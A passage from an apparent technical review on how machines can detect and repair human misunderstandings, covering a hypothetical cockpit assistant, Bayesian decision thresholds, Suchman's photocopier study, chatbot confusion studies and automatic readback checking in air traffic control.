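Here the machine had misunderstood the person, and the person noticed. DIALOGOS only had to recognise that she was correcting it. The pilot in the RIVER example isn't correcting anything, so the assistant has to find the problem without help. But unlike DIALOGOS, the assistant knows what the original message meant.

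Italian callers often corrected the system by repeating their previous words more loudly instead of saying "no". Repetition in Italian usually confirms what someone has said, so a system that compares only the words would confuse corrections with confirmations. An expected answer can also hide a misunderstanding. In another call, DIALOGOS misheard "from Pisa at eight" as "Pisa Aeroporto" and said, "From Pisa Aeroporto. Where are you going to?" The caller gave the kind of answer the system had predicted, "To Firenze", and did not correct the station. The error became clear only when the system asked a yes-or-no question about the whole route.

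In a field trial, 500 people who had never used a computerised telephone service made three calls each. Of the 923 calls evaluated, 84% gave the caller the train times they needed. Danieli credits the expectations with improving the system but reports no comparison with a version that lacked them, so the figure doesn't show how much they contributed.

A system can predict actions as well as words. Callantine (2002), in *Activity Tracking for Pilot Error Detection from Flight Data*, ran the program CATS on data from a NASA Boeing 757 research aircraft. CATS uses each air traffic control clearance to predict what the crew should do next, then compares their actions with the prediction. After a clearance to climb to 16,000 feet, it predicted that a pilot would dial in the new altitude. Instead, a pilot pressed the button for an automatic climb mode. CATS flagged the button press as an error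 only when further data showed that the mode had failed to engage, because nobody had yet set the altitude. The crew later began the climb in a mode CATS had not predicted, and it accepted this as a valid alternative.

A RIVER assistant would need the same patience and tolerance, because pilots often have several correct ways to carry out an instruction. But CATS only detects errors, and those in Callantine's example are trivial. It can detect that a pilot pressed a button too soon, but not what the pilot thought the clearance meant.

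### Finding the reading that explains an odd reply

To get from an odd response to a misunderstanding, a system has to work out which reading of its message would make the response sensible. McRoy and Hirst (1995), in *The Repair of Speech Act Misunderstandings by Abductive Inference*, wrote a program that does this by abduction, which means reasoning from an observation back to assumptions that would explain it. Let T be what the program knows about conversation, B what the speakers have expressed so far, and u the utterance it has just received. The program looks for a set of assumptions A that is consistent with T and B and together with them implies u:

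T ∪ B ∪ A ⊨ u

The assumptions are about what the speaker is doing, such as accepting a request, objecting to it, or answering a remark that one of the two participants has misunderstood.

Their main example is a recorded exchange between Russ and his mother. She asks, "Do you know who's going to that meeting?" These words could announce that she has news, ask Russ for the names, or literally ask whether he knows. Russ takes them as an announcement and says "Who?", the normal reply to somebody with news. She says "I don't know." He says "Oh" and lists the people who are probably going. From Russ's side, the program reasons as follows:

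1. People who announce news know the news, so Russ's mother has presented herself as knowing who is going.
2. "I don't know" contradicts this, so it cannot be the next step after an announcement.
3. The same opening words could have been a request for the names, and someone who makes that request doesn't know the answer.
4. On this reading "I don't know" makes sense. Russ must have mistaken a request for an announcement, so he goes back to her question and answers it as a request.

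Russ discovered his own misunderstanding because his mother's next remark contradicted his reading of her first. An assistant that advises a pilot has to discover the pilot's misunderstanding, and McRoy and Hirst give a separate rule for this. If the assistant's message could also have meant something it didn't intend, and the pilot responds as expected for that other meaning, the pilot may have taken the message that way.

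McRoy and Hirst illustrate this rule with a conversation between two copies of the program. One asks, "When is the dinner for Alfred?" and the other replies, "Is it at seven-thirty?" This is an odd reply to a request for the time, but it would be natural if the second copy had taken the question for a test and offered a guess. The first copy infers this misunderstanding and says, "No, I'm asking you."

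The rule fits the RIVER case. If the pilot believes that RIVER is already behind the aircraft, "descend flight level 240 after passing RIVER" amounts to "descend now", so the assistant should expect the early descent. McRoy and Hirst would call the belief about RIVER a misconception, an error in someone's existing knowledge, such as thinking that Canada is a US state. Here the misconception causes the misunderstanding, so only clarifying the wording may not correct it.

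The program handles only mistakes about what kind of act an utterance performs, such as taking a request for an announcement. It does not cover the pilot's mistake, which is about a detail of an instruction. A person also had to approve or reject the readings the program proposed, so the examples show that the rules can produce the right repairs, but not how often a program would pick the right reading on its own.

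The program considers a misunderstanding only when it finds no coherent reading of a reply. This keeps it from querying every remark, but it also misses some misunderstandings. Russ's "Who?" was already a sign that he had taken his mother's question for an announcement, but it was also an ordinary question, so she answered it. In the model, she may never find out that he misunderstood her.

McRoy and Hirst (1993) discuss a worse case in *Misunderstanding and the negotiation of meaning*. A caller to an experimental voice-message system wanted to leave a message for Eve. The system failed to understand her and asked "Do what?", which she took as a request for the message, so she said "Judy is at home." The system then offered her a choice between leaving messages and listening to them. She asked to leave one for Fred, wrongly believing that the system had recorded the one for Eve. Her request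 was a sign of the misunderstanding, since few people would start a second message before finishing the first, but the system accepted it.

### From signs to a probability

McRoy and Hirst's rule establishes only that a pilot may have misunderstood. To decide whether to interrupt, the assistant needs to know how likely this is. Bayes' rule combines how common misunderstandings are to begin with and how strongly each sign points to one:

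P(misunderstood | early descent) = P(early descent | misunderstood) × P(misunderstood) / P(early descent)

The numbers in this example are illustrative and come from no study. Suppose that pilots misunderstand 2% of messages like the RIVER one. Those who have misunderstood start down early 80% of the time, and those who have not do so 3% of the time, for whatever reason. Then:

P(misunderstood | early descent) = (0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.98) ≈ 0.35

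In 10,000 messages, for example, pilots would misunderstand 200 and start down early after 160 of those. They would also start down early after 294 of the 9,800 messages they did not misunderstand. Misunderstanding therefore accounts for 160 of 454 early descents, or 35%. A pilot who has misunderstood is about 27 times as likely to start down early, but most early descents have some other cause because misunderstandings are rare.

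The assistant has also heard the reply, which left out "after RIVER". Suppose pilots who have misunderstood omit the condition 70% of the time, and other pilots 10% of the time. That leaves 112 of the 160 early descents by pilots who misunderstood and about 29 of the 294 by other pilots, which raises the probability of misunderstanding to about 79%. The reply came before the descent, but counting the two pieces of evidence in either order gives the same result. The omission alone would have raised the probability from 2% to 12.5%.

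The step from 35% to 79% depends on conditional independence. Both among pilots who misunderstood and among pilots who understood, those who descend early must be no more likely than the rest to omit the condition. This is doubtful for pilots who understood, because one who has decided to descend now has little reason to mention RIVER. If half of the 294 replies from these pilots omit the condition, instead of a tenth, there are 147 such replies alongside the 112 from pilots who misunderstood, and the probability of a misunderstanding is only 43%. The assistant would have counted one decision twice by treating the reply and the descent as separate evidence. Designers can avoid this by estimating from recorded exchanges how often the two signs occur together.

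The initial 2% should be estimated just as carefully. If pilots misunderstood only 0.5% of such messages, the same two signs, treated as independent, would imply a 48% probability of misunderstanding instead of 79%.

### When the probability is high enough

People who notice a misunderstanding do not always mention it. *Repairing conversational misunderstandings and non-understandings* (Hirst, McRoy and colleagues, 1994) lists doing nothing as one option, which a person might choose to avoid social awkwardness. An assistant should decide by weighing the harm of staying silent about a real misunderstanding against the harm of raising one that doesn't exist.

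Let p be the probability that the pilot has misunderstood. C_miss is the cost of staying silent when the pilot has misunderstood, and C_false is the cost of speaking up when the pilot has not. If correct decisions cost nothing, silence has an expected cost of p × C_miss and speaking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Speaking up is better when:

(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

which rearranges to:

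p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If missing a misunderstanding is as bad as raising one that doesn't exist, the assistant should speak up when the probability of a misunderstanding is above 50%. If a miss is 20 times as bad, it should speak up above about 5%. This probability threshold is separate from Abbaschian's τ, which sets how large a difference in meaning must be to count as a misunderstanding.

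With a threshold of 5%, the assistant would speak as soon as it heard the incomplete reply, because the probability of a misunderstanding would then be 12.5%. Seven of every eight such reminders would go to pilots who had not misunderstood. This is acceptable under the formula, but a crew that hears so many needless reminders may stop listening to the assistant. A designer should therefore include the effect on later messages in C_false, and check the assumed rates against measured false-alarm rates, such as those from tests of readback checkers.

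The formula also assumes that speaking up always works. If a repair succeeds with probability r, the threshold becomes C_false / (C_false + r × C_miss). When a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 17% if repairs always work and 29% if they work half the time.

Waiting gives the assistant better evidence but makes a repair less likely to succeed in time. On the original figures, with the two signs independent, 125 of every 1,000 replies that leave out RIVER come from pilots who have misunderstood, and 100 of those pilots will start down early. The other 875 replies come from pilots who have not misunderstood, and about 26 of them will start down early too. Suppose a reminder straight after the reply works 90% of the time, and one given once the aircraft is moving works 60%.

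| When the assistant speaks | False alarms | Early descents from misunderstanding not prevented or repaired |
|---|---|---|
| After the incomplete reply | 875 | 10 |
| Only once the aircraft starts down | 26 | 40 |

Speaking up immediately resolves 30 more misunderstandings than waiting, but causes 849 more false alarms. That is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 28 times as bad as a false alarm, which is plausible when there is traffic just below and the reminder is only two words long. With no traffic nearby, it is better to wait. If a late reminder worked only 30% of the time, the break-even ratio would fall to about 14.

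### Other explanations for the same descent

So far, the calculation has grouped together every cause other than misunderstanding. The next table divides the 454 early descents by cause. The numbers are again illustrative, and they are still based on the more cautious assumption that half of the replies from pilots who have not misunderstood leave out the condition.

| Cause | Early descents per 10,000 messages | Those where the reply omits RIVER | Share after both signs | Fitting response |
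|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | 160 | 112 | 43% | "Not yet, after RIVER" |
| Assistant's information is out of date | 100 | 70 | 27% | Update the record |
| Pilot disagrees | 100 | 55 | 21% | Ask for the reason, or give one |
| Pilot missed the message | 34 | 17 | 7% | Give the whole message |
| Slip of the hand | 60 | 5 | 2% | "Aircraft is descending" |

Misunderstanding is the likeliest single cause, but the chances are still better than even that something else has happened.

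Disagreement is especially hard to tell from misunderstanding. A sign helps distinguish two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. Pilots who misread the condition descend at once, but so do pilots who reject it, so watching the altimeter for longer doesn't help. Turbulence on the weather radar does help, because it gives the pilot a reason to leave the level. Service records can show which reasons pilots actually have for not following a warning.

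The pilot's words are usually more informative. McRoy and Hirst use "challenge" for a reply that shows understanding of a remark but denies that it was appropriate. "We can't wait for RIVER" is a challenge, and it mentions the condition, so the pilot must have received the condition. Their program tries to interpret a reply as a challenge before trying to interpret it as a sign of misunderstanding.

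But people sometimes object to things that nobody proposed. In one of McRoy and Hirst's examples, A asks "Do you have a quarter?", B answers "I never lend money", and A explains that the question was meant as an offer. B's objection came from a misunderstanding. Similarly, a pilot who says "No, not into that cloud now" may be refusing an immediate descent that the assistant never asked for. The assistant has to check what the pilot is objecting to before it treats the reply as disagreement.

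An assistant for military transport crews, CAMA, made part of this distinction in simulator trials in 1997 and 1998. *Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions* (Lenz and Onken, 2000) describes how CAMA compared the pilot's behaviour with two models, one based on handbooks and regulations and the other on the individual pilot's habits. It then used the mission's goals to classify any departure from these models as an error or as intentional. If it classified the departure as an error, it warned the pilot and proposed a correction, and if it classified it as intentional, it changed its own plan to match. Ten German air force pilots flew three simulated missions each and rated the system favourably, but the paper gives no figures for how often CAMA classified departures correctly. Two classes are also too few for choosing a repair, because a misunderstanding, a missed message and a slip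 would all count as errors.

### Asking before correcting

Asking a question first can reveal the cause but delays the correction. Let W be the cost of correcting a pilot who has not misunderstood, and D the cost of the delay when the pilot has. If the question itself costs almost nothing, correcting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W and asking has an expected cost of p × D. Asking is better when:

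p < W / (W + D)

If W and D are equal, the assistant should ask at any probability below 50%, including the 43% in the table. If a wrong correction is four times as harmful as the delay, it should ask at any probability below 80%. With traffic close below, the delay does far more harm than an unnecessary correction, so the assistant should say "not yet" immediately.

A wrong correction can do harm. For example, if the controller has lifted the restriction, a pilot who obeys the assistant will level off against the current clearance.

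The wording of a question affects what it can reveal. A pilot who believes that RIVER is behind the aircraft will sincerely answer "yes" to "Are you descending after RIVER?" A more open question would bring out the false belief. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2020) includes a formal dialogue protocol with such a move, called "what-did-you-understand". A speaker uses it to ask what the other party assumed on hearing an argument that left something unsaid. In the example, a policeman cannot see why a man named Frazier has answered as he did, so he first asks what Frazier meant. Frazier only repeats his answer, which shows that he has nothing to add, and the policeman can then ask what Frazier had understood. It makes sense to ask what Frazier meant first, because his reply may have a simple explanation unrelated to misunderstanding.

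A crew in mid-descent has little time for two questions, but the assistant can cover most of this in one turn by saying "I have 240 after RIVER. Has that changed?" The first half repeats the missing condition, which may be all that a pilot who overlooked it needs. The second half makes it easy for a pilot with a newer clearance to say so. A pilot who is wrong about where RIVER is may well answer "No, we've passed it", which tells the assistant what to correct.

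### When the assistant is wrong

The whole approach depends on the system being right, but the system's picture of the situation may be wrong or out of date. CATS has this weakness because Callantine assumes the aircraft is working normally and supplying good data.

The objection applies less to detecting a misunderstanding than to repairing one. If a pilot answers "220" to an instruction that said 240, the assistant can detect the mismatch by comparing the answer with what its message meant, even if 240 was the wrong level. But repeating "240" is a useful repair only if the level is correct.

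The assistant should also include its own error among the possible explanations, as the table does. If designers set the probability of that error to zero, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever the pilot says or does. If they give it even a small probability, much the same evidence that raises the probability of a misunderstanding will raise it too. In the table, out-of-date information leads to an early descent after only 1% of messages, but it accounts for 27% of the cases with both signs. Lenz and Onken similarly accept that a crew may depart from CAMA's proposals because of factors the designers left out, and CAMA takes the crew's action as new input.

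This only partly answers the objection, because designers can include only the errors they have thought of. If the navigation database has RIVER in the wrong place and nobody has allowed for that, the assistant will keep attributing the error to the pilots. The pilot's answer to a question is not conclusive either, because a pilot who says "we're cleared now" may have misheard the controller. When the pilot and the assistant disagree about the clearance and there is time for a radio call, the sensible course is to ask the controller.

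## Field studies and chat records of people misreading machines

The assistant in the RIVER example can compare its predictions with a spoken reply, an autopilot setting and the aircraft's level. Many machines have much less evidence to check. To study such a case, the anthropologist Suchman (1985) filmed people using an unfamiliar photocopier for *Plans and Situated Actions*, a Xerox report that became a book in 1987. In most of her episodes, a person misunderstood the machine, and the machine's program then misjudged what the person was doing.

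### A photocopier with an expert help system

Users had complained that the copier was "too complicated", which puzzled its designers. Suchman first spent about 20 hours in offices watching new users work from written instructions. They were visibly confused, and so was she, which convinced her she needed video. Xerox's answer to such problems was the expert help system. According to *On rereading* (Duguid, 2013), the idea was that designers could make the machine understand users who could not understand it.

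The help system began with questions about the originals and the copies the user wanted. The program used the answers to identify the job, chose a plan for it, and displayed the plan's instructions a few at a time. Each display ended with an instruction to do something the machine could detect, such as closing a cover, and doing it brought up the next display. The program treated this action as proof that the user had understood the whole display, including any steps the machine could not detect.

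Each time the program detected a change, it started from the final step of the job and worked backwards until it found a requirement the user had not yet met. It then displayed the instruction for that requirement. When one pair of users repeated a job with the covers already in position, the program correctly skipped the steps they had done. But it had no record of those steps and checked only the machine's current state. It could not detect what was on a page, whether a document lay on the glass, or anything the users said.

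Suchman chose tasks that had given new users trouble in offices, then left people alone with the machine. She encouraged them to work in pairs, because two people sharing a job tell each other what they think is going on. She transcribed the videos in four columns:

1. what the users said and did that the machine could not detect;
2. the few actions it could detect;
3. what the machine displayed or did;
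4. the designers' reason for that response.

The users and the machine shared only the two middle columns. By comparing the outer two, Suchman could see where the users' understanding of the situation had diverged from the program's model of it.

### The false alarm

One pair wanted five two-sided copies of a bound document. The copier needed loose pages for this, so the plan called for copying each page once to make a loose master. They copied the first page correctly. One of them looked at the output and said, "We're supposed to have 5 copies and we only got one." The other asked what to do, and both studied the display in silence.

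The display showed the correct next step, which was to open the document cover and remove the original. This didn't help them, because they were looking for a way to fix an error they had not made. Later they guessed that the machine would produce the other four copies by itself, and waited. After 11 seconds they decided that they probably had to do the whole procedure five times. They only had to lower the document handler, as the display showed. But they thought the job was finished, so this step looked like tidying up, which Suchman compares to putting away the bowls after baking a cake.

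Suchman calls this a false alarm because a misconception led the users to see an error in their actions where there was none. For a detection system, though, this would be a miss, because the users had misunderstood the procedure and the program detected nothing.

### The garden path

In what Suchman calls a garden path, the user does something wrong that happens to satisfy the program, and the error goes unnoticed. Another pair wanted four copies of a loose document with several pages. On earlier copiers, people placed pages on the glass one at a time. This copier needed all the pages at once, and the display said so, but nothing in the recording suggests that the pair read that instruction. In Suchman's columns, slightly condensed, the episode ran as follows:

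| Not detectable by the machine | Detected | Displayed | Designers' reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The users load only page one, meaning to do the others in turn | A document in the handler | Press Start | Ready to print |
| After the copies come out, one asks, "So it made four of the first?" | Start selected | The copies are ready; remove the original | Job complete |
| She takes out page one, holds page two over the handler and asks if it says to put it in yet | Handler empty | Remove the copies | Copies still in the tray |
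| She puts in page two | A document in the handler | Remove the original | Original still in the machine |

She had just removed one page and put in another, so she took the last instruction as a description of what she had done. She was waiting for the machine to copy page two, but the program would not continue until the handler was empty.

Anyone who knew the copier would have noticed the problem when the user asked, "So it made four of the first?" In conversation, a third-position repair would have come next. The user looked at the display for an answer. It showed that the copies had been made, which was true whether she was copying a single page or the first of three.

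The program went wrong here because its sensors gave the same reading in both cases. A user who correctly loads a one-page document puts something in the handler, and so does one who wrongly loads the first page of three. If d is the sensor reading, then:

P(d | misunderstood) = P(d | understood)

Under Bayes' rule, such a reading does not change the probability of a misunderstanding. If, for example, 10% of new users load their pages wrongly, the probability that a new user has done so is still 10% after the sensor registers a page. The copier's program wrongly treated the reading as confirmation and went on to the next step.

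Suchman accepts that designers could have added a test for this error, such as checking whether there was more than one page. But they would have had to foresee the error, and the next one might need a different test. A more general remedy is to sense more of what the user does, as later experiments try to do with gaze and body signals.

People who teach a task in person depend on access to the learner's responses that the copier lacked. Suchman cites a study by Burke of instructors who helped an apprentice assemble a toy water pump. Face to face, the instructors began with minimal descriptions and watched the apprentice's actions to see whether more was needed. On the telephone, they listened for the apprentice to confirm or repeat the instructions. When they had no way to get a response, they tended to explain too much, apparently to prevent every possible difficulty.

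### How users interpreted the next display

The copier's users treated each display as a response to their last action. They took a new instruction to mean they had done the previous step correctly. If nothing happened, they concluded the step was incomplete. A repeated instruction was ambiguous, because it could mean "do that again" or "you did that wrong".

The program also repeated instructions for a reason that has no equivalent in conversation. When told to slide the document cover to the left, several users closed the whole attachment that held the cover. This undid an earlier step, so the program went back to the instruction for opening the attachment. One pair did not notice the repetition. One of them said she hadn't slid anything, "I just banged it down", but her partner thought they must have done the step correctly because the display had changed. Another pair recognised the instruction,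 checked each part of it, found that they had done it all, and could not see what else they were supposed to do.

If the RIVER assistant goes on to its next routine message while the aircraft is leaving its level, the pilot may take this to mean that the descent is correct. If it repeats "descend flight level 240 after passing RIVER" in the same tone, a pilot who is already descending may hear an instruction to carry on. Like Schegloff, Suchman observes that people usually reword an instruction that someone has misunderstood. Still, repetition sometimes worked on the copier. One pair found the real document cover when they went through the steps a second time.

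Suchman avoided controlled comparisons and predefined coding categories, so her study shows how such misunderstandings arise but not how often.

### Replies to Suchman

Suchman argued more broadly that the designers had confused plans with actions. People use a plan much as a traveller uses a map, by constantly relating it to what they find around them, which a program that has only the plan cannot do. Duguid, rereading the book after 25 years, writes that the interactions in Suchman's recordings rarely followed either the human's plan or the machine's.

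The best-known reply is Vera and Simon's *Situated Action: A Symbolic Interpretation*, which argued that programs working with symbols can account for such behaviour too. Suchman answered them in the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1993. Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator* quotes a later, more conciliatory statement in which she agrees that people make plans and find them useful. She objects there that the expert system assumed people were carrying out a plan, but had too little access to what they were doing to follow them that way.

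This last point holds whoever was right about plans, because even a program with a perfect theory of human action would have received the same reading from the document handler. Machines have become able to process speech since the 1980s, so one could now pick up much of what Suchman recorded in her first column. But her users talked through what they were doing only because they worked in pairs. Two pilots may well discuss an instruction aloud, but a pilot flying alone has no reason to say "so it wants me down now".

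### Signs of confusion in chat records

Chatbots receive everything the user types but seldom receive any record of what the user does next, which is roughly the opposite of the copier's limitation. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, looked for signs of difficulty in such text. They drew on the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of 2,626 people in the United States who agreed to share them for payment. They selected about 43,100 conversations on finance and 41,500 on health from July to October 2025.

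One of their two measures is repeated prompting, where a user makes much the same request twice. A program removes common words from each pair of prompts and compares the sets of words that remain, T₁ and T₂. The similarity score is the largest of three numbers:

- how closely the two strings of characters match;
- the share of all the words that the prompts have in common, |T₁ ∩ T₂| / |T₁ ∪ T₂|;
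- 0.85 times the share of the shorter prompt's words that also appear in the longer one.

A score of 0.72 or more counts as a repetition. If someone asks a chatbot to "compare fixed and tracker mortgages" and then to "compare fixed and tracker mortgages over ten years", every word of the first request reappears in the second. The score is therefore at least 0.85 and the program counts a repetition, although the user may have understood the first answer and wanted more detail. If a confused user rephrases the question in entirely new words, the score is zero. The measure also does not distinguish between users who repeat themselves because the machine misread their request and those who do so because they cannot follow its answer.

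The other measure counts messages in which users say the answer itself confused them, such as "I don't get your answer", separately from questions about the subject. Wang and colleagues call this "AI-induced misunderstanding", but most of it is non-understanding, since these users know they haven't understood.

Wang and colleagues trained a language model as a classifier to find these messages. It achieved a macro-averaged F1 score of 0.971 out of 1 on the tenth of the labelled data that they held back for testing. F1 combines the share of flagged messages that were correctly flagged with the share of true cases that the classifier finds.

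This score probably overstates how well the classifier works. Of the 1,482 examples labelled as confusion about the answer, only 322 came from real users, and GPT-5.5 wrote the rest. All 4,248 examples with no request for clarification were real. A classifier could therefore score well partly by recognising machine-written text. Confusion also made up 23% of the labelled examples but is probably much rarer in ordinary chats. If 5 messages in 1,000 expressed real confusion, and the classifier found them all but also flagged 1% of the others, about two-thirds of the messages it flagged would be false alarms.

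Wang and colleagues do not report how often either sign of difficulty occurred overall. They report odds ratios, which compare conversations that differ in one respect while allowing for the other factors they measured:

| Purpose of the finance conversation | Odds ratio for repeated prompting | Odds ratio for saying the answer was confusing |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a simple fact | 0.81 | 0.75 |
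| Complex research | 2.13 | 1.28 |
| Comparing options | 1.36 | 1.81 |
| Learning about a topic | 1.80 | 2.57 |

If, again for illustration, 5% of other finance conversations included a complaint of confusion, an odds ratio of 2.57 would mean about 12% of conversations about learning did. An assistant estimating the probability of a misunderstanding should therefore vary its starting value by the kind of message. A request for one number probably needs less checking than an explanation of something unfamiliar.

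In finance conversations, longer answers were associated with fewer complaints of confusion when the text was loosely packed with information, but with more when it was dense. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a user shows signs of difficulty, a system could reduce the density, break up the task or ask which part was unclear. They did not test these remedies, and their correlational results don't show that the remedies would reduce confusion.

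### Failures that users did not mention

Counting complaints misses the problems that people don't report. To estimate how many there are, *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to classify 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. This public collection was recorded in 2023 and 2024 from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return. The model found some kind of failure in 62,557 of the conversations. In 79% of these, the user gave no visible sign that anything was wrong. In 12% the user reacted, and in 9% the user reacted to some problems but not others.

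These were failures by the machine. In a "silent mismatch", for instance, the chatbot answers a different question from the one the user meant, but the answer is plausible enough that neither of them mentions the mismatch. In a "confidence trap", the user accepts a wrong answer. Neither category covers an operator who misreads a correct answer, so the 79% is not an estimate of how often operators' misunderstandings go unnoticed.

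The figure also depends on how long people stayed. In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message and so left no reaction to the answer. Among conversations with more than one user message, the share of failures with no visible sign falls to 50%. That second figure is the better guide to a cockpit, where the exchange continues, but a monitor relying on complaints would still miss half of the failures.

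Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate dropped from 41.7% to below 10%. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, which was almost inevitable because no user saw the new answers.

Language models made the classifications. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on the type of failure in 94% of cases when both worked from the same summary of each conversation, and in 86% when they read the conversations directly. However, both models could be wrong even when they agree. Bensen showed models from ten families the exchange in which a chatbot had reversed his meaning after "Got it", and none of them identified the reversal without prompting. Bensen tested only one exchange and scored it alone, but the result suggests that a model reviewing the record may also miss a misunderstanding that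 looks normal to the people involved.

Some misunderstandings leave no trace because people are good at making sense of whatever they are told. Suchman recounts an experiment by the sociologist Garfinkel in which students asked a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The counsellor's answers were random, yet the students found sensible advice in them. When answers contradicted each other, the students decided that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or had some deeper reason. A transcript of such a session would show a satisfied client. Similarly, if a chat user misread a correct answer, found that it made sense and left, no analysis of the text alone could distinguish that user from a satisfied one who had understood the answer.

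### How often chatbots ask first

If users do not report problems, the machine could ask. Potts and Sudhof's annotations tag answers where the model's failure to clarify the request first was a problem. In the 2,000 single-message conversations, 39.5% of the original ChatGPT answers received this tag, compared with 21.7% of answers by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The share of answers that rested on an unstated assumption fell from 15.8% to 10%.

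The improvement is plausible, but the measurement is unreliable. The annotating models agreed on the first tag only 63% of the time, not far above chance. The tag also concerns whether the machine had understood the user, which an assistant might check by asking "Do you mean the next waypoint or the destination?" The annotations don't measure how often chatbots check the user's interpretation, for example by asking a pilot "Are you descending now or at RIVER?"

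Even a well-chosen repair can fail if the user cannot act on it. In *Repair as Representational Work*, Sato (2026) analysed 18 public accounts by people who had built software with AI. In two of them, the user received help, once from another person and once in the system's own output, but could not act on it. In one case, a reviewer made two suggestions, and the user carried out the one that could be restated as an instruction but abandoned the one that called for a judgement first. Sato relies on what people later wrote about themselves and presents the pattern as something to investigate. If the pattern holds in a cockpit, "stay at this level until RIVER" is a better repair than "check your restriction".

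Most of these users were working outside their expertise, on matters such as tax, illness or code they could not read. Pilots and controllers know their subject and use standard phrases, so they should need fewer explanations. Rules also require them to respond. A pilot who receives a clearance by radio has to read it back, whereas a chat user can close the window without replying.

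## Tests of automatic readback checking

Pilots must read back most of the instructions they receive by radio, so researchers can count how often the reply fails to match the message. This makes air traffic control the best-measured case of checking an operator's reply. In almost all of this work, though, the pilot misunderstands a human controller, not the machine, which listens to both and warns the controller.

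An assistant that sends its own messages would have an exact record of what it had said, but it would still have to recognise the pilot's speech, work out what it means and compare it with the message. It would also lack a human controller listening for errors. Whether it checks a controller's messages or its own, a readback checker covers only what pilots say, so it would not have helped at Tokyo's Haneda airport in 2024, where a crew read back an instruction correctly and then acted wrongly.

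### Readback errors and how often controllers catch them

*An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) describes a review by a former controller and three pilots of 47 hours of tape from eight American centres that handle cruising traffic. Controllers issued 3,576 clearances, and pilots made 27 readback errors (0.8%). Controllers missed three of these errors. Pilots also asked for a repeat 51 times, so they noticed a problem themselves about twice as often as they made a readback error.

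Clearances with five or more pieces of information made up 4% of the total but accounted for 26% of the errors. Radio frequencies accounted for 37% of the readback errors, and crossing restrictions, which resemble the RIVER condition, for 18%. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) examined ten hours of tape from June 2016 and found that frequencies were still the main problem, accounting for most of the readback errors.

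Controllers miss more readback errors in other settings. Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues (2021), in *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition to Increase ATM Safety*, compare Cardosi's result with her later study of control towers and a study of approach control by Morrow, Lee and Rodvold. Helmke and colleagues suggest that controllers miss more errors when they handle more transmissions in the same time. The German Aerospace Center led their EU-funded project, HAAWAII, which aimed to build a readback checker. Jameel and Helmke (2023), in *Lessons Learned from the Speech Recognition and Understanding project HAAWAII*, give broader ranges, which appear in the last row of the table.

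| Setting | Readback errors | Errors that controllers caught |
|---|---|---|
| En route, 1993 | 0.8% | 89% |
| Tower, 1994 | Under 1% | 63% |
| Approach, 1993 | Under 1% | About 50% |
| HAAWAII team's range, 2023 | 1–4% | 40–60% |

The 89% figure is based on only 27 errors. At 95% confidence, the true share that en route controllers miss could be anywhere from about 2% to 29%. Error rates also depend on what researchers count. One study found errors in as many as one in sixteen transmissions. In the recordings from Iceland that the HAAWAII team later used, 4% of exchanges contained an error, but in about half of these the readback was missing rather than wrong. Unlike a wrong readback, which usually reveals a particular mistake, a missing one gives the controller no evidence of what the pilot understood.

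Not every readback error comes from a misunderstanding. A pilot may say "two five zero" by a slip of the tongue but correctly set 240. So the rates in the table are only a rough guide to how often pilots misunderstand.

### From sound to alert

A readback checker transcribes both transmissions. It then puts the meaning of each into a standard form, compares the two, and raises an alert if they differ in a way that matters.

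Comparing the words directly does not work. In one example from Helmke and colleagues, a controller says "reduce one eight zero knots until DME four miles" and the pilot answers "one eighty to DME four" (DME is equipment that measures distance). The readback is correct, though almost all the wording differs. The HAAWAII team therefore converts each transmission into a callsign, a command, a value with its unit, and any condition. In an example from CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, "after dexon descend ten thousand feet or below" becomes a command to descend with the condition "when passing DEXON".

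The RIVER exchange would look like this:

| Part | Message | Reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callsign | The assistant's own aircraft | None | No other aircraft involved |
| Command | Descend | Descend | Match |
| Value | 240 | 240 | Match |
| Unit | Flight level | None | Acceptable omission |
| Condition | When passing RIVER | None | Alert |

The checker has to allow for ordinary omissions. At one of the three air traffic services that supplied recordings, pilots left out the unit in 42% of transmissions, and a controller alerted each time would soon ignore every alert. Pilots may also read the instructions back in a different order or leave out the callsign in a continuing conversation. But Helmke and colleagues require the conditions to match, so the checker should flag the RIVER reply.

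The check works only if the extraction step recognises "after passing RIVER" as a condition. If it misses the condition in a controller's transmission, the message and the reply will appear to match. An assistant that sent the message itself would avoid this mistake because it would already have the condition on record. It could still misjudge the reply, because a checker built around standard phrases may not recognise "we stay up here until RIVER" as the same instruction. A word-perfect readback will also pass even if the pilot is wrong about where RIVER is.

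The planned alert shows controllers a yellow light as soon as the checker finds a mismatch. The light turns red if the controller does not react within a few seconds, and goes out once the controller corrects the pilot.

### What HAAWAII achieved

Helmke and colleagues set two targets in 2021. The checker should find at least half of all readback errors, and no more than 10% of its alerts should be false. They then calculated how accurate command recognition would have to be to meet these targets.

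The best earlier system for real recordings had recognised 92% of controllers' commands correctly and 0.6% wrongly, and had rejected the rest as uncertain. For pilots, Helmke and colleagues assumed 85% and 2%. The checker finds an error only if it recognises both sides correctly, and it raises a false alert if it gets either side wrong. With errors in 2% of readbacks, this gives:

Errors found = 0.92 × 0.85 ≈ 78%

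Wrong recognition on either side ≈ 0.6% + 2% = 2.6%

False share of alerts = (0.98 × 0.026) / (0.02 × 0.78 + 0.98 × 0.026) ≈ 62%

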